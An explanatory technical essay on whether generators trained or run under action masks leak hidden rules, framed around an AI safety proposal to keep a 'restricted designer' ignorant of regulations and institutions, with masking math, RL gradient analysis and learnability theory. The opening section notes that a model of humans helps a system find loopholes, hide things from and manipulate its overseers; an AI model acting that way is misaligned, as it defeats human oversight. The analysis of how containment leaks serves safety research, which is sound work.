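# Do generators learn hidden rules from masked outputs?

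## Masks, hidden rules and the restricted designer

Many programs that write text, play games or produce engineering designs work by making a series of choices. At each step, the program, called the generator, assigns a probability to every available option and draws one. A second program, the checker, can apply a set of rules by removing the options that break them before the draw. Engineers call the list of options still permitted a mask. They use masks to keep a language model's output within the grammar of a programming language and to stop a game-playing program from trying illegal moves. Masking works even if the generator has not learned the rules.

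A generator might learn hidden rules even when a mask enforces them. Over time, it produces many masked outputs that follow the rules, and these may end up in its training data or input. Any knowledge of the rules that it gains this way is leakage. Leakage matters for an AI safety proposal in which builders deliberately withhold regulations from a designer and pair it with a checker that makes its designs legal. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on such a designer. The available evidence comes from games, structured text, molecules and computer code, and some of it is more applicable to the designer than the rest.

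### Why keep a designer ignorant

A restricted designer is a system built for technical work and denied other kinds of knowledge, such as how people and institutions behave. Regulations are hard to classify because they mix technical and institutional information. The UK government's *Approved Document K* (2013), the guidance on stairs for England, gives step heights in millimetres. It also names the Secretary of State who approves the guidance, the building control bodies that builders must notify of most work, and the enforcement notice that an owner may receive if the work falls short. A system that absorbs enough of this learns who has authority over its designs and how they react, which would help it act in the world but isn't needed to design a staircase. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at MIRI and DeepMind, warn that a good model of people makes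 it easier to find the loopholes they overlook, hide things from them and manipulate them. They add that a good-looking design is stronger evidence of a good design when the system that produced it has no model of the people judging it.

Developers already withhold knowledge from models, though usually for a different reason. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses a blocklist and then a classifier to remove documents about biological threats from a language model's training data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also mixes in training steps that push the model away from the unwanted subject, in this case medicine. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens (word fragments) of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. That experiment measures resistance to someone who deliberately restores the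 knowledge, whereas leakage would restore it by accident, through the designer's own corrected work.

### How a mask works

In an invented example, a stair designer has to choose the height of a riser, the vertical part of a step, from four options of 160, 180, 200 and 240 mm. It gives each a probability of 0.25. A hidden rule caps risers at 220 mm, so the checker strikes out 240 mm, and the probability of each remaining option rises to one third. The cap matches the real one for private stairs in England.

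In general the generator computes a score $z_a$ for each option $a$ in the current situation $s$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

The mask is a function $m(a,s)$ that equals 1 if the option is permitted and 0 if it is forbidden. The masked probability is

$$q(a \mid s) = \frac{m(a,s)\,e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m(b,s)\,e^{z_b}} = \frac{m(a,s)\,p(a \mid s)}{\alpha(s)}$$

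where $\alpha(s)$ is the total probability that the generator, left to itself, puts on permitted options. For the stair designer $\alpha$ is 0.75, and 0.25 divided by 0.75 is one third. In practice programmers often replace the forbidden option's score with a huge negative number, which comes to the same thing. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through a case with exactly these proportions: four game actions at 0.25, one of them invalid, and three at 0.33 afterwards.

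None of this requires changing the generator. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an ordinary language model, and its checker is a parser that reads the text so far and returns the tokens that may come next. But the checker needs access to the model's probabilities at every step, which rules out commercial services that keep them private.

A designer makes many choices in a row, and the mask for each one depends on the choices before it. After choosing the riser, the designer chooses the going, the horizontal depth of a step. The English guidance allows a private stair a riser as high as 220 mm and a going as short as 220 mm, but it also limits the pitch to 42 degrees, and using both values gives a pitch of 45 degrees. A checker for the real guidance would therefore remove the 220 mm going from the options after a 220 mm riser but keep it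 after a 180 mm one. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every finished output obeys the rules if the checker always keeps the partial output completable and lets the generator stop only on a legal output.

Step-by-step masking generally changes how often each legal output appears, compared with letting the generator run freely and discarding the illegal outputs. This matters for leakage. Alpay and Senturk give an example in which the only legal outputs are "a" and "ba". The generator starts with "a" 60% of the time and with "b" 40% of the time. Both letters can begin a legal output, so the mask leaves the first step alone and 40% of masked outputs begin with "b". The mask then forces an "a" after the "b", although this generator would write one there only 1% of the time by itself. If it ran freely and only the legal outputs were kept, about 6% of them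 would begin with "b". *AdapTrack* (2025) and *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) are among the papers that propose corrections, but ordinary masking does not include them. A collection of masked outputs therefore reflects both the rule and some distortion from the way the checker applied it, and a generator that learns from the collection may learn both.

### What can come out, and what the generator prefers

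A second stair designer, also hypothetical, strongly favors tall steps. It gives 240 mm a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three heights 0.01. Under the same mask, it produces each of those three heights a third of the time, just as the first designer does, so nobody could tell the two apart from the finished stairs alone. Without the checker, the first designer breaks the rule a quarter of the time and the second breaks it 97% of the time.

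The two designers differ only in $\alpha$, which is 0.75 for the indifferent one and 0.03 for the devoted one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as two probability distributions move apart, is a standard measure of how far a mask has shifted a generator from its unmasked behavior. For a single masked step it equals $-\ln \alpha$, which is about 0.29 for the indifferent designer and 3.5 for the devoted one. These divergences add up over a sequence, as *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out. In its toy example of a language model forced into a rigid format, $\alpha$ stayed below 0.53 at every step and was near zero for the early tokens.

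In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) state that their method's guarantees concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". When they asked for database queries and let the model write column names freely, all 90 queries on one test set named a column that did not exist. A mask that allows only the real column names makes that error impossible, but it does not change the model's own probabilities for any given piece of text, so the error would return once the mask was removed. A perfect record under a mask is therefore not evidence for or against leakage.

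### Three routes by which the rule could get in

If the stair designer runs only under the mask, is never trained again and is never given its earlier work, no information about the 220 mm cap can leak to it, because the masked outputs have no path back.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a chosen set of examples, provides the most obvious one. Suppose somebody saves ten thousand of the designer's masked outputs, perhaps because clients liked them, and trains the designer to imitate them. The collection contains plenty of risers at 160, 180 and 200 mm but none at 240, although the designer used to favour that height as much as any other. The effect on 240 then depends on whether the training update applies the mask. An unmasked update computes probabilities as if there were no mask, so raising the probabilities of the three permitted heights lowers the probability of the fourth. A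 masked update computes probabilities after applying the mask, which removes the score for 240 from the sum.

In reinforcement learning, the designer has no examples to copy. It chooses a riser under the mask, the finished stair is scored for comfort or timber cost, and training makes high-scoring choices more likely. The older practice was to let the program make the forbidden choice and penalize it, so each penalty taught it something about the rule. Under a mask, no stair with 240 mm risers is ever scored, and it is less obvious whether the designer learns anything from that lack of feedback.

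The context route involves no training. A designer built on a language model reads its own earlier choices as part of its input. Forty flights into a large building, that input includes a long list of risers with no 240 among them. If an unmasked designer had a one-in-four chance of choosing 240 each time, it would go twenty draws without one about three times in a thousand. A generator that can pick up on the pattern might begin to avoid 240 mm by itself for the rest of the job, then lose the habit when the session ends because its parameters never changed. If the checker instead lets the designer propose 240, rejects it and has the designer draw again, each choice has the same probabilities as under a mask, but the rejections may stay in the context as an explicit record of the rule.

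### Four grades of knowing a rule

The question "Has the designer learned the rule?" has at least four answers, and each needs its own test because they can differ. Since leakage is a gain, every test must also compare the designer with itself before it worked under the mask or, better, with a twin that did the same work with a checker that permits everything.

**Compliance without the mask** is how often the generator stays within the rules when the checker is off. The stair designer starts at 75%, since three of its four heights are legal. If it reaches 95% after a year of masked work, some of the increase may be leakage. In a test of this kind, Huang and Ontañón trained a game-playing program with a mask, removed the mask, and counted the invalid selections. The twin matters because compliance can rise for reasons unrelated to the rule. If clients reward comfortable stairs, the designer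 will choose tall risers less often whether or not anyone forbids them.

A generator could also have **internal features that predict validity** without using them. The usual test for such features is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the generator's internal activity whether an option is valid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure, the correlation between a network's internal activity in game situations where an action is valid and its activity in situations where the action is invalid. A high correlation means the network treats the two kinds of situation similarly.

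Results like these are easy to over-interpret. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the correlation for one action also fell in a program trained without any mask. They attributed this to the program having almost stopped using the action, without having learned when it was valid. They also successfully trained some networks to predict validity directly, but that training itself teaches the networks about validity. A test for leakage therefore has to keep the generator frozen while the probe is trained. Even then, a probe will probably be able to separate 240 from 200 in a frozen stair designer, because the designer represents height. This would be evidence of leakage only if the probe separated them better than it does in the earlier designer or the twin.

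**Statable knowledge** is knowledge that the generator can put into words or use in a different task. To test for it, one can ask the designer for the tallest permitted riser, or show it somebody else's drawing and ask which steps are illegal. A designer that avoids 240 mm out of habit might fail both tests. A language model may answer correctly only because it saw the number 220 in public building guidance during its original training, so a fair test would use an arbitrary cap that no real code contains. The mask also limits what the designer can state, because a zero looks the same whether it comes from the law, physics or a manager's preference. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses the same ones and zeros to exclude impossible actions, impose rules of thumb and enforce provably optimal actions. A designer could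 report correctly that it never gets to use 240 mm without knowing that a regulation is involved.

**Institutional knowledge**, which the restriction was meant to keep out, covers who makes and enforces the rules, why, and how they respond. For real stairs, it includes the fact that English builders may meet the requirement in a way the guidance doesn't describe, and should discuss it with the building control body if they want to. It also includes the fact, from the UK government's *Protection from falling, collision and impact* (2013) page, that a Building Safety Regulator has had a duty to keep standards under review since April 2023. One could test for this knowledge by asking the designer who would object to a 240 mm riser, what they could do about it and what argument might win an exception. A stricter test would be to set a task where such knowledge helps and see whether the designer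 uses it.

The invented mask seems unlikely to teach any of that, since it amounts to three ones and a zero for each riser. A long run of masks across many kinds of building would carry more information. The Scottish Government's *4.3 Stairs and ramps* caps risers at 220 mm on private stairs and 170 mm on all others, and it allows private stairs a steeper pitch because the people who live there know the stair from frequent use. The difference between the two caps would give a designer that encountered both a little information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly expected that even a task that appears unrelated to people, such as solving puzzles, would carry some information about who set it and why.

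## Theory: what each kind of training step teaches

A training step changes a generator by raising some of its scores and lowering others. Whether the stair designer learns the 220 mm cap depends on how training changes its score for a 240 mm riser. The push on a score is the change that one training example produces, before it is multiplied by the learning rate, a small constant that sets the step size. A negative push makes the option less likely unless the other scores fall too.

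For now, we assume that the designer stores a separate score for every option in every situation, as in a table, so training on one situation doesn't change the scores for the others. Real generators share parameters between situations, which changes some of the results, but the effects are easier to see in the simple case.

Most of them follow from one property of the softmax function. If a training example contains option $a$, training raises $\log p(a)$, and the effect on the score of any option $b$ is

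$$\frac{\partial \log p(a)}{\partial z_b} = \mathbf{1}[a=b] - p(b)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ equals 1 if $b$ is the option in the example and 0 otherwise. The score of the option in the example rises by one minus its current probability, and every other score falls by its own current probability.

### Imitating masked outputs

Suppose the designer trains on its saved stairs with an unmasked update. The average push on option $b$ is $q(b) - p(b)$, its share of the masked outputs minus the designer's own probability for it. A 240 mm riser never appears in the masked outputs, so its push starts at $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$. The push on each permitted height starts at $1/3 - 1/4$, or about $+0.083$. Every example lowers the 240 mm score by the same amount, whichever permitted height it contains.

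The training loss, the average of $-\log p(a)$ over the collection, shows how much of the rule remains to be learned. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) contains an identity that separates the rule from everything else. For any distribution $r$ that covers only permitted options,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, q) - \log \alpha$$

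Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, q)$ measures how far the designer's preferences among the permitted heights differ from those in the collection. The rule enters only through $-\log \alpha$. If the collection matches the designer's current masked outputs, $r$ equals $q$ and the divergence is zero. For the stair designer, $-\log \alpha$ is then 0.415 bits of a total loss of 2 bits. The other 1.585 bits come from the variety among three equally common heights, which training cannot remove. The 0.415 bits shrink to zero only if the designer obeys the rule without the mask, so this kind of training directly rewards leakage.

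Fine-tuning corrects frequent rule-breaking quickly but takes a long time to remove the remainder, because the push shrinks along with the probability of breaking the rule. With a learning rate of one and the average push at each step, the indifferent designer needs about 75 steps to bring 240 mm from 25% down to 1%, and about 750 to reach 0.1%. The devoted designer starts at 97%, where the push is much larger ($-0.97$), and falls to about 25% in five steps.

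The loss on a longer output is the sum of the losses at each step, and the rule adds to it only at steps where the mask removed something the generator might have chosen. In Alpay and Senturk's example of "a" and "ba", the rule adds nothing at the first letter. Having to stop after "a" adds 3.3 bits, because the generator would have stopped there only 10% of the time, and having to write "a" after "b" adds 6.6 bits. Fine-tuning teaches both forced steps but leaves the choice of first letter unchanged, so the distortion remains, and the trained generator writes "ba" about 40% of the time even without the mask.

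### Leaving the forbidden score out of the sum

A masked update raises $\log q(a)$ instead of $\log p(a)$. The forbidden score doesn't appear in $q$, so its gradient is zero. The unmasked loss is $-\log p(a) = -\log q(a) - \log \alpha$, and masking removes the $-\log \alpha$ term, which is the part that teaches the rule.

Huang and Ontañón work this out for their four game actions, which start with equal scores and all earn a reward of 1. If the program draws the first action with no mask, the pushes are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask forbids the third action and the update applies it, they are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Drawing under the mask but updating without it, which Huang and Ontañón call naive invalid action masking, gives the same pushes as using no mask, so the third action gets a push of −0.25 even though the program never drew it.

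They also prove that the masked update is a valid policy gradient, meaning that it points in the direction that most increases expected reward. The proof treats the mask as a function of the scores that leaves permitted scores alone and replaces forbidden ones with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are a differentiable function of the program's parameters, as the standard policy gradient theorem requires. But the expected reward is that of the program and the mask together, and the proof doesn't cover how the program would behave without the mask. A masked update can therefore be valid and still teach the program nothing about the rule.

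An option's probability can still change when the push on its score is zero. Suppose clients like only 180 mm risers, and masked updates continue until the designer chooses 180 mm 99% of the time under the mask. The score for 240 mm has not moved, but the score for 180 mm has risen so far that the unmasked probability of 240 mm drops from 25% to about 3%. Compliance without the mask therefore rises from 75% to 97%, although the designer has received no information about the cap. The twin with the permissive checker would develop the same preference for 180 mm. If clients later want all three permitted heights equally often, retraining brings the unmasked probability of 240 mm back to 25%.

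Some current language-model training uses masked updates for only part of the output. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) describes a system that picks a conversational strategy from a restricted set of labels and then writes a sentence. Its update computes the strategy probabilities over only the permitted labels, but the sentence probabilities over the ordinary vocabulary. It also leaves forced formatting tokens out of the loss. This has the same effect as a masked update on those tokens, because a forced token has a masked probability of 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Unmasked imitation would train the model on every forced token it had given a low probability. Whether leakage is possible can therefore depend on a small detail of the training code, and can differ between two parts of the same output.

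### Rewards and the baseline

Reinforcement learning weights each choice by how well it turned out. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, the update from each draw is the softmax expression above multiplied by $r(a) - b$, where $r(a)$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline, the level the reward must exceed to make the choice more likely. The difference $r(a) - b$ is called the advantage.

Without a mask, a constant baseline doesn't change the average update, only its noise. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) explains that the baseline's contributions cancel when averaged over the generator's own choices, because the probabilities always add up to one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that this no longer holds when the samples come from a different policy. This is the case when the draws are masked but the update is not, because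 the samples come from $q$ and the update uses $p$.

The next derivation does not come from a published paper, and it relies on the assumption of separate scores for each situation. Let $f$ be the forbidden option and $\bar r$ the average reward of the masked draws. Every draw is a permitted option, so it pushes the forbidden score by $(r(a) - b)(0 - p(f))$. Averaged over the draws, this becomes

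$$-p(f)\sum_a q(a)\,\bigl(r(a) - b\bigr) = -p(f)\,(\bar r - b)$$

or minus the forbidden probability times the average advantage of the permitted options.

Suppose a 180 mm riser earns a reward of 1 and the other two permitted heights earn 0, so $\bar r$ is one third. Without a baseline, the average push on 240 mm is $-0.25 \times 1/3$, or about $-0.083$. The push is zero with an exact baseline of one third, and about $+0.042$ with a baseline of 0.5. In that last case, training increases the designer's preference for 240 mm, even though it has never been able to use that height.

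The choice of reward values also matters. If the client gives 0 for a good stair and −1 for a poor one, the preferences are the same as before, but without a baseline the push on 240 mm becomes about $+0.167$. The same mask and client can therefore make the designer more or less compliant, depending on the reward values. An unmasked update doesn't always leak the rule as imitation does.

Related algebra appears in research on AsymRE, a method that deliberately sets the baseline below the average reward by some amount $\delta$. Both *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interpret this as adding imitation of the policy that produced the samples. When that policy is a masked generator, the low baseline adds $\delta$ times the fine-tuning push. In the stair example, having no baseline is the same as setting $\delta$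 to one third, and a third of $-0.25$ is the $-0.083$ found above.

With an exact baseline, masked and unmasked updates change each score by the same amount on average: about $+0.222$ for 180 mm, $-0.111$ for each of the other permitted heights and zero for 240 mm. Any average difference between them therefore comes from error in the baseline. Updates from individual draws still differ, because the unmasked update lowers the 240 mm score by about 0.167 after a good stair and raises it by 0.083 after a poor one, while the masked update never changes it.

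| Training step | Average push on the forbidden score | Stair designer at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, unmasked update | $-p(f)$ | −0.25 |
| Fine-tuning, masked update | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, unmasked update | $-p(f)(\bar r - b)$ | −0.083 with no baseline, 0 with an exact one |
| Reinforcement learning, masked update | 0 | 0 |

Exact baselines are rare in practice. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of REINFORCE whose baseline is a value function, an estimate of future reward that the program learns during training. If the estimate starts near zero and rewards are positive, the baseline is too low until it catches up, and it may fall behind again whenever the designer improves. Forbidden scores drop while the baseline is too low and stop dropping once it catches up, whereas imitation keeps lowering them for as long as the forbidden option has any probability.

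Other methods compare outputs within a group. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, train language models on samples drawn under a grammar mask but use unmasked probabilities for the update. They argue that masked probabilities would hide how little probability the model gives a valid output. The baseline for each output is the average reward of the others produced from the same input, so the advantages in a group add up to zero. Because all the outputs start from the same input, the pushes on forbidden first tokens cancel.

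The cancellation fails later in the output, after the group has split into branches. On a branch where outputs score 0.3 above the group average, a forbidden token with a probability of 0.25 gets an average push of $-0.075$. On a branch that scores 0.3 below average, the push is $+0.075$. A generator trained this way to design stairs might learn to follow the rules in promising designs but become more likely to break them in poor ones.

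An unmasked update can also correct for having drawn its samples from a restricted distribution. *When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits a language model's sampling to tokens that both the model and a teacher rank highly, where only the teacher has access to expert guidance. It then multiplies the usual update ratio by $\alpha$, the probability that the model itself gives to the remaining tokens. For the stair designer without a baseline, this shrinks the push on 240 mm from $-0.083$ to $-0.0625$. The designer would get the same push if it worked without a checker and every 240 mm riser earned a reward of zero, so the correction treats an untried option as if it had been tried and graded.

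Wang and colleagues use a restricted sample only when all eight ordinary attempts at a problem have failed and the restricted sample's answer is correct. The sample then replaces one of the failures. One success among seven failures has an advantage of 7/8, so training on the sample always lowers the probability of the tokens that the restriction excluded. Wang and colleagues intend this effect, because their method is meant to pass some of the teacher's guidance on to the model. Applied to a restricted designer, the same procedure would efficiently leak the rules.

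### When situations share parameters

A neural network uses shared weights across situations instead of a separate cell for each one. In the simplified model that Zabounidis and colleagues analyze, each situation $s$ has a list of features $\phi(s)$, and the score of option $a$ is $z_a(s) = \phi(s)^\top w_a$, with the same weights $w_a$ in every situation. A push on an option's score in one situation therefore also moves its score in another, in proportion to the overlap of their features. If a house and a factory have an overlap of 0.8, a push of $-0.25$ on 240 mm in the house also lowers the score for 240 mm by 0.2 in the factory, where it might be legal.

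Zabounidis and colleagues prove that this can exponentially suppress a valid action before a program reaches a situation that permits it. Their theorem covers programs that train without a mask and learn from trying invalid actions. The same overlap would affect a designer that imitates masked outputs with an unmasked update, which could end up avoiding tall risers in more cases than the checker requires.

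Because the weights are shared, a masked update can also change a forbidden score indirectly. Training on houses still contributes nothing to the 240 mm score. But if factory clients are allowed 240 mm risers and like them, training on factories raises the shared weights for 240 mm, and the designer becomes more likely to choose that height in an unmasked house. If factory clients dislike tall risers, the designer becomes less likely to choose it. Either change comes from factory clients' preferences, but someone using a naive compliance test could mistake it for knowledge of the rule.

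Training a value function can give the network information about the rule more directly. Suppose 180 mm and 240 mm risers both earn a reward of 1 wherever they are permitted, and other heights earn nothing. A designer that chooses evenly among permitted heights averages one half in factories but one third in houses. To predict these averages, its value function has to distinguish factories from houses, and the averages differ because of the cap. If the value function shares features with the part of the network that chooses risers, information about the rule can reach those features even when every update to the choices is masked.

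Zabounidis and colleagues overgeneralize when they state that under masking the shared layers get no signal to tell valid situations from invalid ones. Their own network shares its features with a value function, which could provide such a signal. Still, the high correlations they measured in masked programs suggest that little of this information reached those layers in their games.

Many training methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for spreading its probability over many options so that it keeps exploring. If the bonus covers all four heights, it counteracts leakage in a designer that has started to avoid 240 mm. When that height has a probability of 5% and the other three share the rest equally, the bonus pushes the score for 240 mm up by about 0.088 times the bonus's weight. For the devoted designer, the same bonus pushes that score down, because it favors an even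 spread over the heights whether or not they are permitted. A bonus that covers only the permitted heights doesn't change the forbidden height's score.

Penalties for moving too far from the base model, the version before this training, can also preserve old behavior. Suppose the stair designer is trained to imitate its masked outputs, with a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its current probabilities and its original ones. If the penalty and the imitation loss have equal weight, the designer ends up choosing 240 mm about 10% of the time without the mask, and more training does not lower that rate. The same penalty would keep a base model that already obeyed the rule from drifting away from it.

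How a penalty is written can matter more than the base model. For each sampled output, the loss in GrammarRL adds a penalty of $\beta$ times the difference between the output's log-probability under the trained model and under the frozen base model. The base model's log-probability is constant, so it drops out when the loss is differentiated as written. The remaining term has the same effect as raising the baseline by $\beta$, and it pushes every forbidden token's score up by $\beta$ times its current probability. This effect would average out to zero with unmasked sampling, but under a mask it works steadily against learning the grammar's rules, whether or not the base model followed those rules.

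## Theory: what permitted examples can reveal about a rule

If the permitted outputs fit several rules equally well, no generator can identify from them alone which rule is in force. Theorists have studied a version of this problem since 1967, when E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out a language purely from correct examples. In this theory, a language is any set of strings, so the set of legal stair designs counts as one.

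### Identifying the rule

Gold's learner has a collection of candidate languages and sees an endless sequence of strings from one of them. The strings can come in any order and repeat, but every string in the language must appear eventually. After each string the learner guesses a language, and nobody tells it whether the guess is correct. It identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, it keeps making the same correct guess. Gold's main negative result is that if a collection contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can identify every member of it in the limit (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*).

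A simpler collection shows why. Suppose a riser's height can be any positive whole number of millimeters, and the rule is either a cap at some number or no cap. An adversary shows the learner 1 mm repeatedly until it guesses a cap of 1, then 2 mm until it guesses a cap of 2, and so on. If the learner never guesses one of these caps, it fails when that cap is the true rule. If it guesses every cap, the adversary shows every height, so the true rule is no cap and the learner has been wrong infinitely often. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a similar proof using evenly spaced integers.

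In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that, if a program can decide whether any given string belongs to any given candidate language, a collection of languages is identifiable exactly when some procedure can list a telltale for every language in it. A telltale is a finite set of a language's strings that no smaller candidate language inside it also contains. Once the telltale has appeared, the learner can guess that language without risking that the true one is a smaller set inside it. The rule "no cap" has no telltale, because any finite set of heights also fits under some cap.

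The stair designer has only four heights to choose from, so 15 possible rules permit at least one height. It can identify any of these rules by always guessing that the heights it has seen so far are the only legal ones, but it can't tell when its guess has become correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that this problem arises even with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of even-length strings. However many even-length strings the learner has seen, the next one could have odd length. Similarly, a thousand stairs without a 240 mm riser don't prove that the rule forbids that height if somebody else chooses which stairs to show.

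Reaching the limit can also take impossibly many examples. In a building with forty flights, about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ combinations of heights avoid 240 mm. If the rule could ban any set of combinations, Gold's guarantee would require every legal combination to appear. In practice, a designer can learn a rule for such buildings only by assuming that it has a simple form, such as one cap for every flight.

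A legal design can show that a guess at the rule is too strict, but as Lange and colleagues point out, no legal design can show that a guess is too permissive. A designer that starts by assuming everything is allowed and waits for a counterexample will therefore never change its guess.

### Obeying a rule without identifying it

Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's setup but change the learner's task from naming the language to producing a string in it that the learner hasn't yet seen. They assume that the candidate languages form a numbered list, which may be infinite, that each candidate contains infinitely many strings, and that the learner can check whether a string belongs to any particular candidate. The learner still gets no feedback. They prove that a single algorithm succeeds for every such list. After some finite number of examples, every string it produces is valid.

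Suppose the designer knows that legal riser heights form an unbroken range and has seen legal risers of 150 and 200 mm. Every height between those two is legal, whatever the cap is. If the designer can specify heights finely enough, it will never run out of new legal ones, so it can obey the rule forever without knowing whether 210 mm is legal. Similarly, strings of even length belong to both languages in the two-candidate example, so a learner that produces only those never produces an invalid string.

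Some lists are harder because the candidates that fit the examples have nothing else in common. The general algorithm finds what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call critical languages. A candidate is critical if it fits every example so far and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits. Each critical language therefore lies inside the one before. Any earlier candidate that doesn't contain the whole true language stops fitting once an example falls outside it, so the true language eventually becomes critical and remains so. At step $t$ the algorithm considers the first $t$ candidates and produces a string from the last critical one. That candidate will eventually be either the true language or a subset of it, although the algorithm never determines which candidate is the true one.

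This approach can reduce variety because the algorithm may draw from an ever narrower part of the true language. In the range example, the designer never tries 210 or 220 mm, even if both are legal. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes that the definition of successful generation allows a generator to leave out valid strings.

This theorem is about an algorithm that starts with a list of possible rules. A neural network trained on masked stairs has no such list, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether the network would follow the rule without the mask. The theorem does show that following a rule requires less knowledge than identifying it.

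### Absence as evidence

Gold's assumption that an adversary can withhold a legal string for any length of time is too pessimistic for a designer that learns from its own masked outputs. Those outputs are random draws, and the designer's probabilities determine how often each height should appear.

Without a ban on 240 mm, the stair designer would choose it a quarter of the time, so the probability that 16 independent designs all avoid it is $0.75^{16}$, or about 0.01. With a ban, that probability is 1. If the designer initially gave a ban a 1% probability, those 16 designs would raise it to about 50%, and 16 more would raise it to 99%.

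Each design multiplies the odds of the ban by $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the designer's unmasked probability of a permitted choice. In bits, this is $-\log_2 \alpha$, or 0.415 for the stair designer, the same quantity that the rule adds to the training loss in unmasked fine-tuning. The devoted designer, which would choose 240 mm 97% of the time, provides 5.1 bits per design, so two of its designs give stronger evidence than 16 from the indifferent designer. If a designer would choose the banned option only once in a thousand times, it takes about 4,600 designs to match the evidence from those 16.

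Expectations like these can partly replace the counterexamples that Gold's learner lacks. Johnson (2004) describes an argument in cognitive science that children who receive no negative information about language must have an innate mechanism that keeps them from settling on too permissive a grammar. A generator's expectation about how often an option should appear, which it might have acquired in earlier training, can have a similar effect.

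The calculation assumes that the designs are independent. If the designer picks one height per building and repeats it on forty flights, the building counts as one observation. The calculation also assumes that nothing else, such as clients' taste for comfortable stairs, removed the tall risers. A designer trained on somebody else's stairs would need to know that person's habits to tell whether a missing height was unexpected.

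Even unlimited data of this kind can't determine the exact cap, because any cap from 200 mm to just below 240 mm permits the same three heights and so produces the same masks and stairs. A menu in steps of 10 mm would narrow the range to between 220 mm and just below 230 mm, but it would also require more data. If the designer chose evenly among the nine heights from 160 to 240 mm, it would take about 40 designs, instead of 16, for the absence of 230 mm to become equally surprising.

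Masked outputs contain zero bits about a rule that forbids only what the designer would never choose. For example, if the designer would never choose a 400 mm riser, $\alpha$ is 1 with or without a ban on that height. Finished outputs therefore leak the most about rules that conflict with what the designer would otherwise do.

### Inferring constraints deliberately

Some researchers have built algorithms to recover hidden rules from permitted behavior. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a model of how a person would act without the unknown constraints. The model includes the person's goal, such as taking a short path, and gives each possible route $\xi$ a probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is the route's total reward. The algorithm then compares the predicted routes with demonstrations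 in which the person obeyed the constraints.

Banning a set of routes raises the probability of those that remain. The ban that best explains the demonstrations is therefore the one that removes the most predicted probability without removing any demonstrated route. If a ban can cover anything, the best fit always comes from forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only bans on a single location, action or feature. They add these one at a time, starting with the ban that removes the most probability, and stop when the next would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another way to prevent excessive bans, by subtracting a penalty that grows with the size of the constraint set.

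In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm recovered constraints on locations, actions and features but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so the simulated travelers would almost never have made that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm could fit the data closely and still infer many constraints that did not exist.

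A second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm learned the walkers' normal preferences from recordings without the obstacle, then correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle of the space. It also wrongly marked three clear squares as forbidden. The test depended on the recordings of unrestricted behavior. Similarly, a test for leakage needs a version of the designer from before it worked under the mask.

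For the indifferent stair designer, the algorithm would find the ban immediately, since 240 mm is the only missing height and has 25% of the predicted probability. But the stopping threshold prevents the algorithm from finding rules about rare choices. A ban that removes a share $m$ of the predicted probability improves the fit by $-\ln(1-m)$. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1, which with natural logarithms excludes any ban that removes less than about 9.5%. The algorithm would then never infer a ban on an option chosen once in a thousand times, even from a million designs. Lowering the threshold would let the algorithm find such bans, but it would also admit more false ones.

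The algorithm requires every demonstration to obey the rule, and masked outputs always do. However, it models a constraint as discarding whole illegal routes, whereas a mask acts at each step and can leave the legal outputs in different proportions than discarding would. The algorithm might therefore wrongly count some of that distortion as evidence about the rules if it were used on masked outputs.

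### How much each kind of feedback reveals

A checker can also give the designer more information than the finished stairs do. It can return pass or fail for a height the designer proposes, or it can show the designer the whole mask. The most information an answer can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, and a mask over four heights carries at most four, one for each height. A finished riser has four possible values, so it carries at most two bits, although most of that information reflects the designer's random choice.

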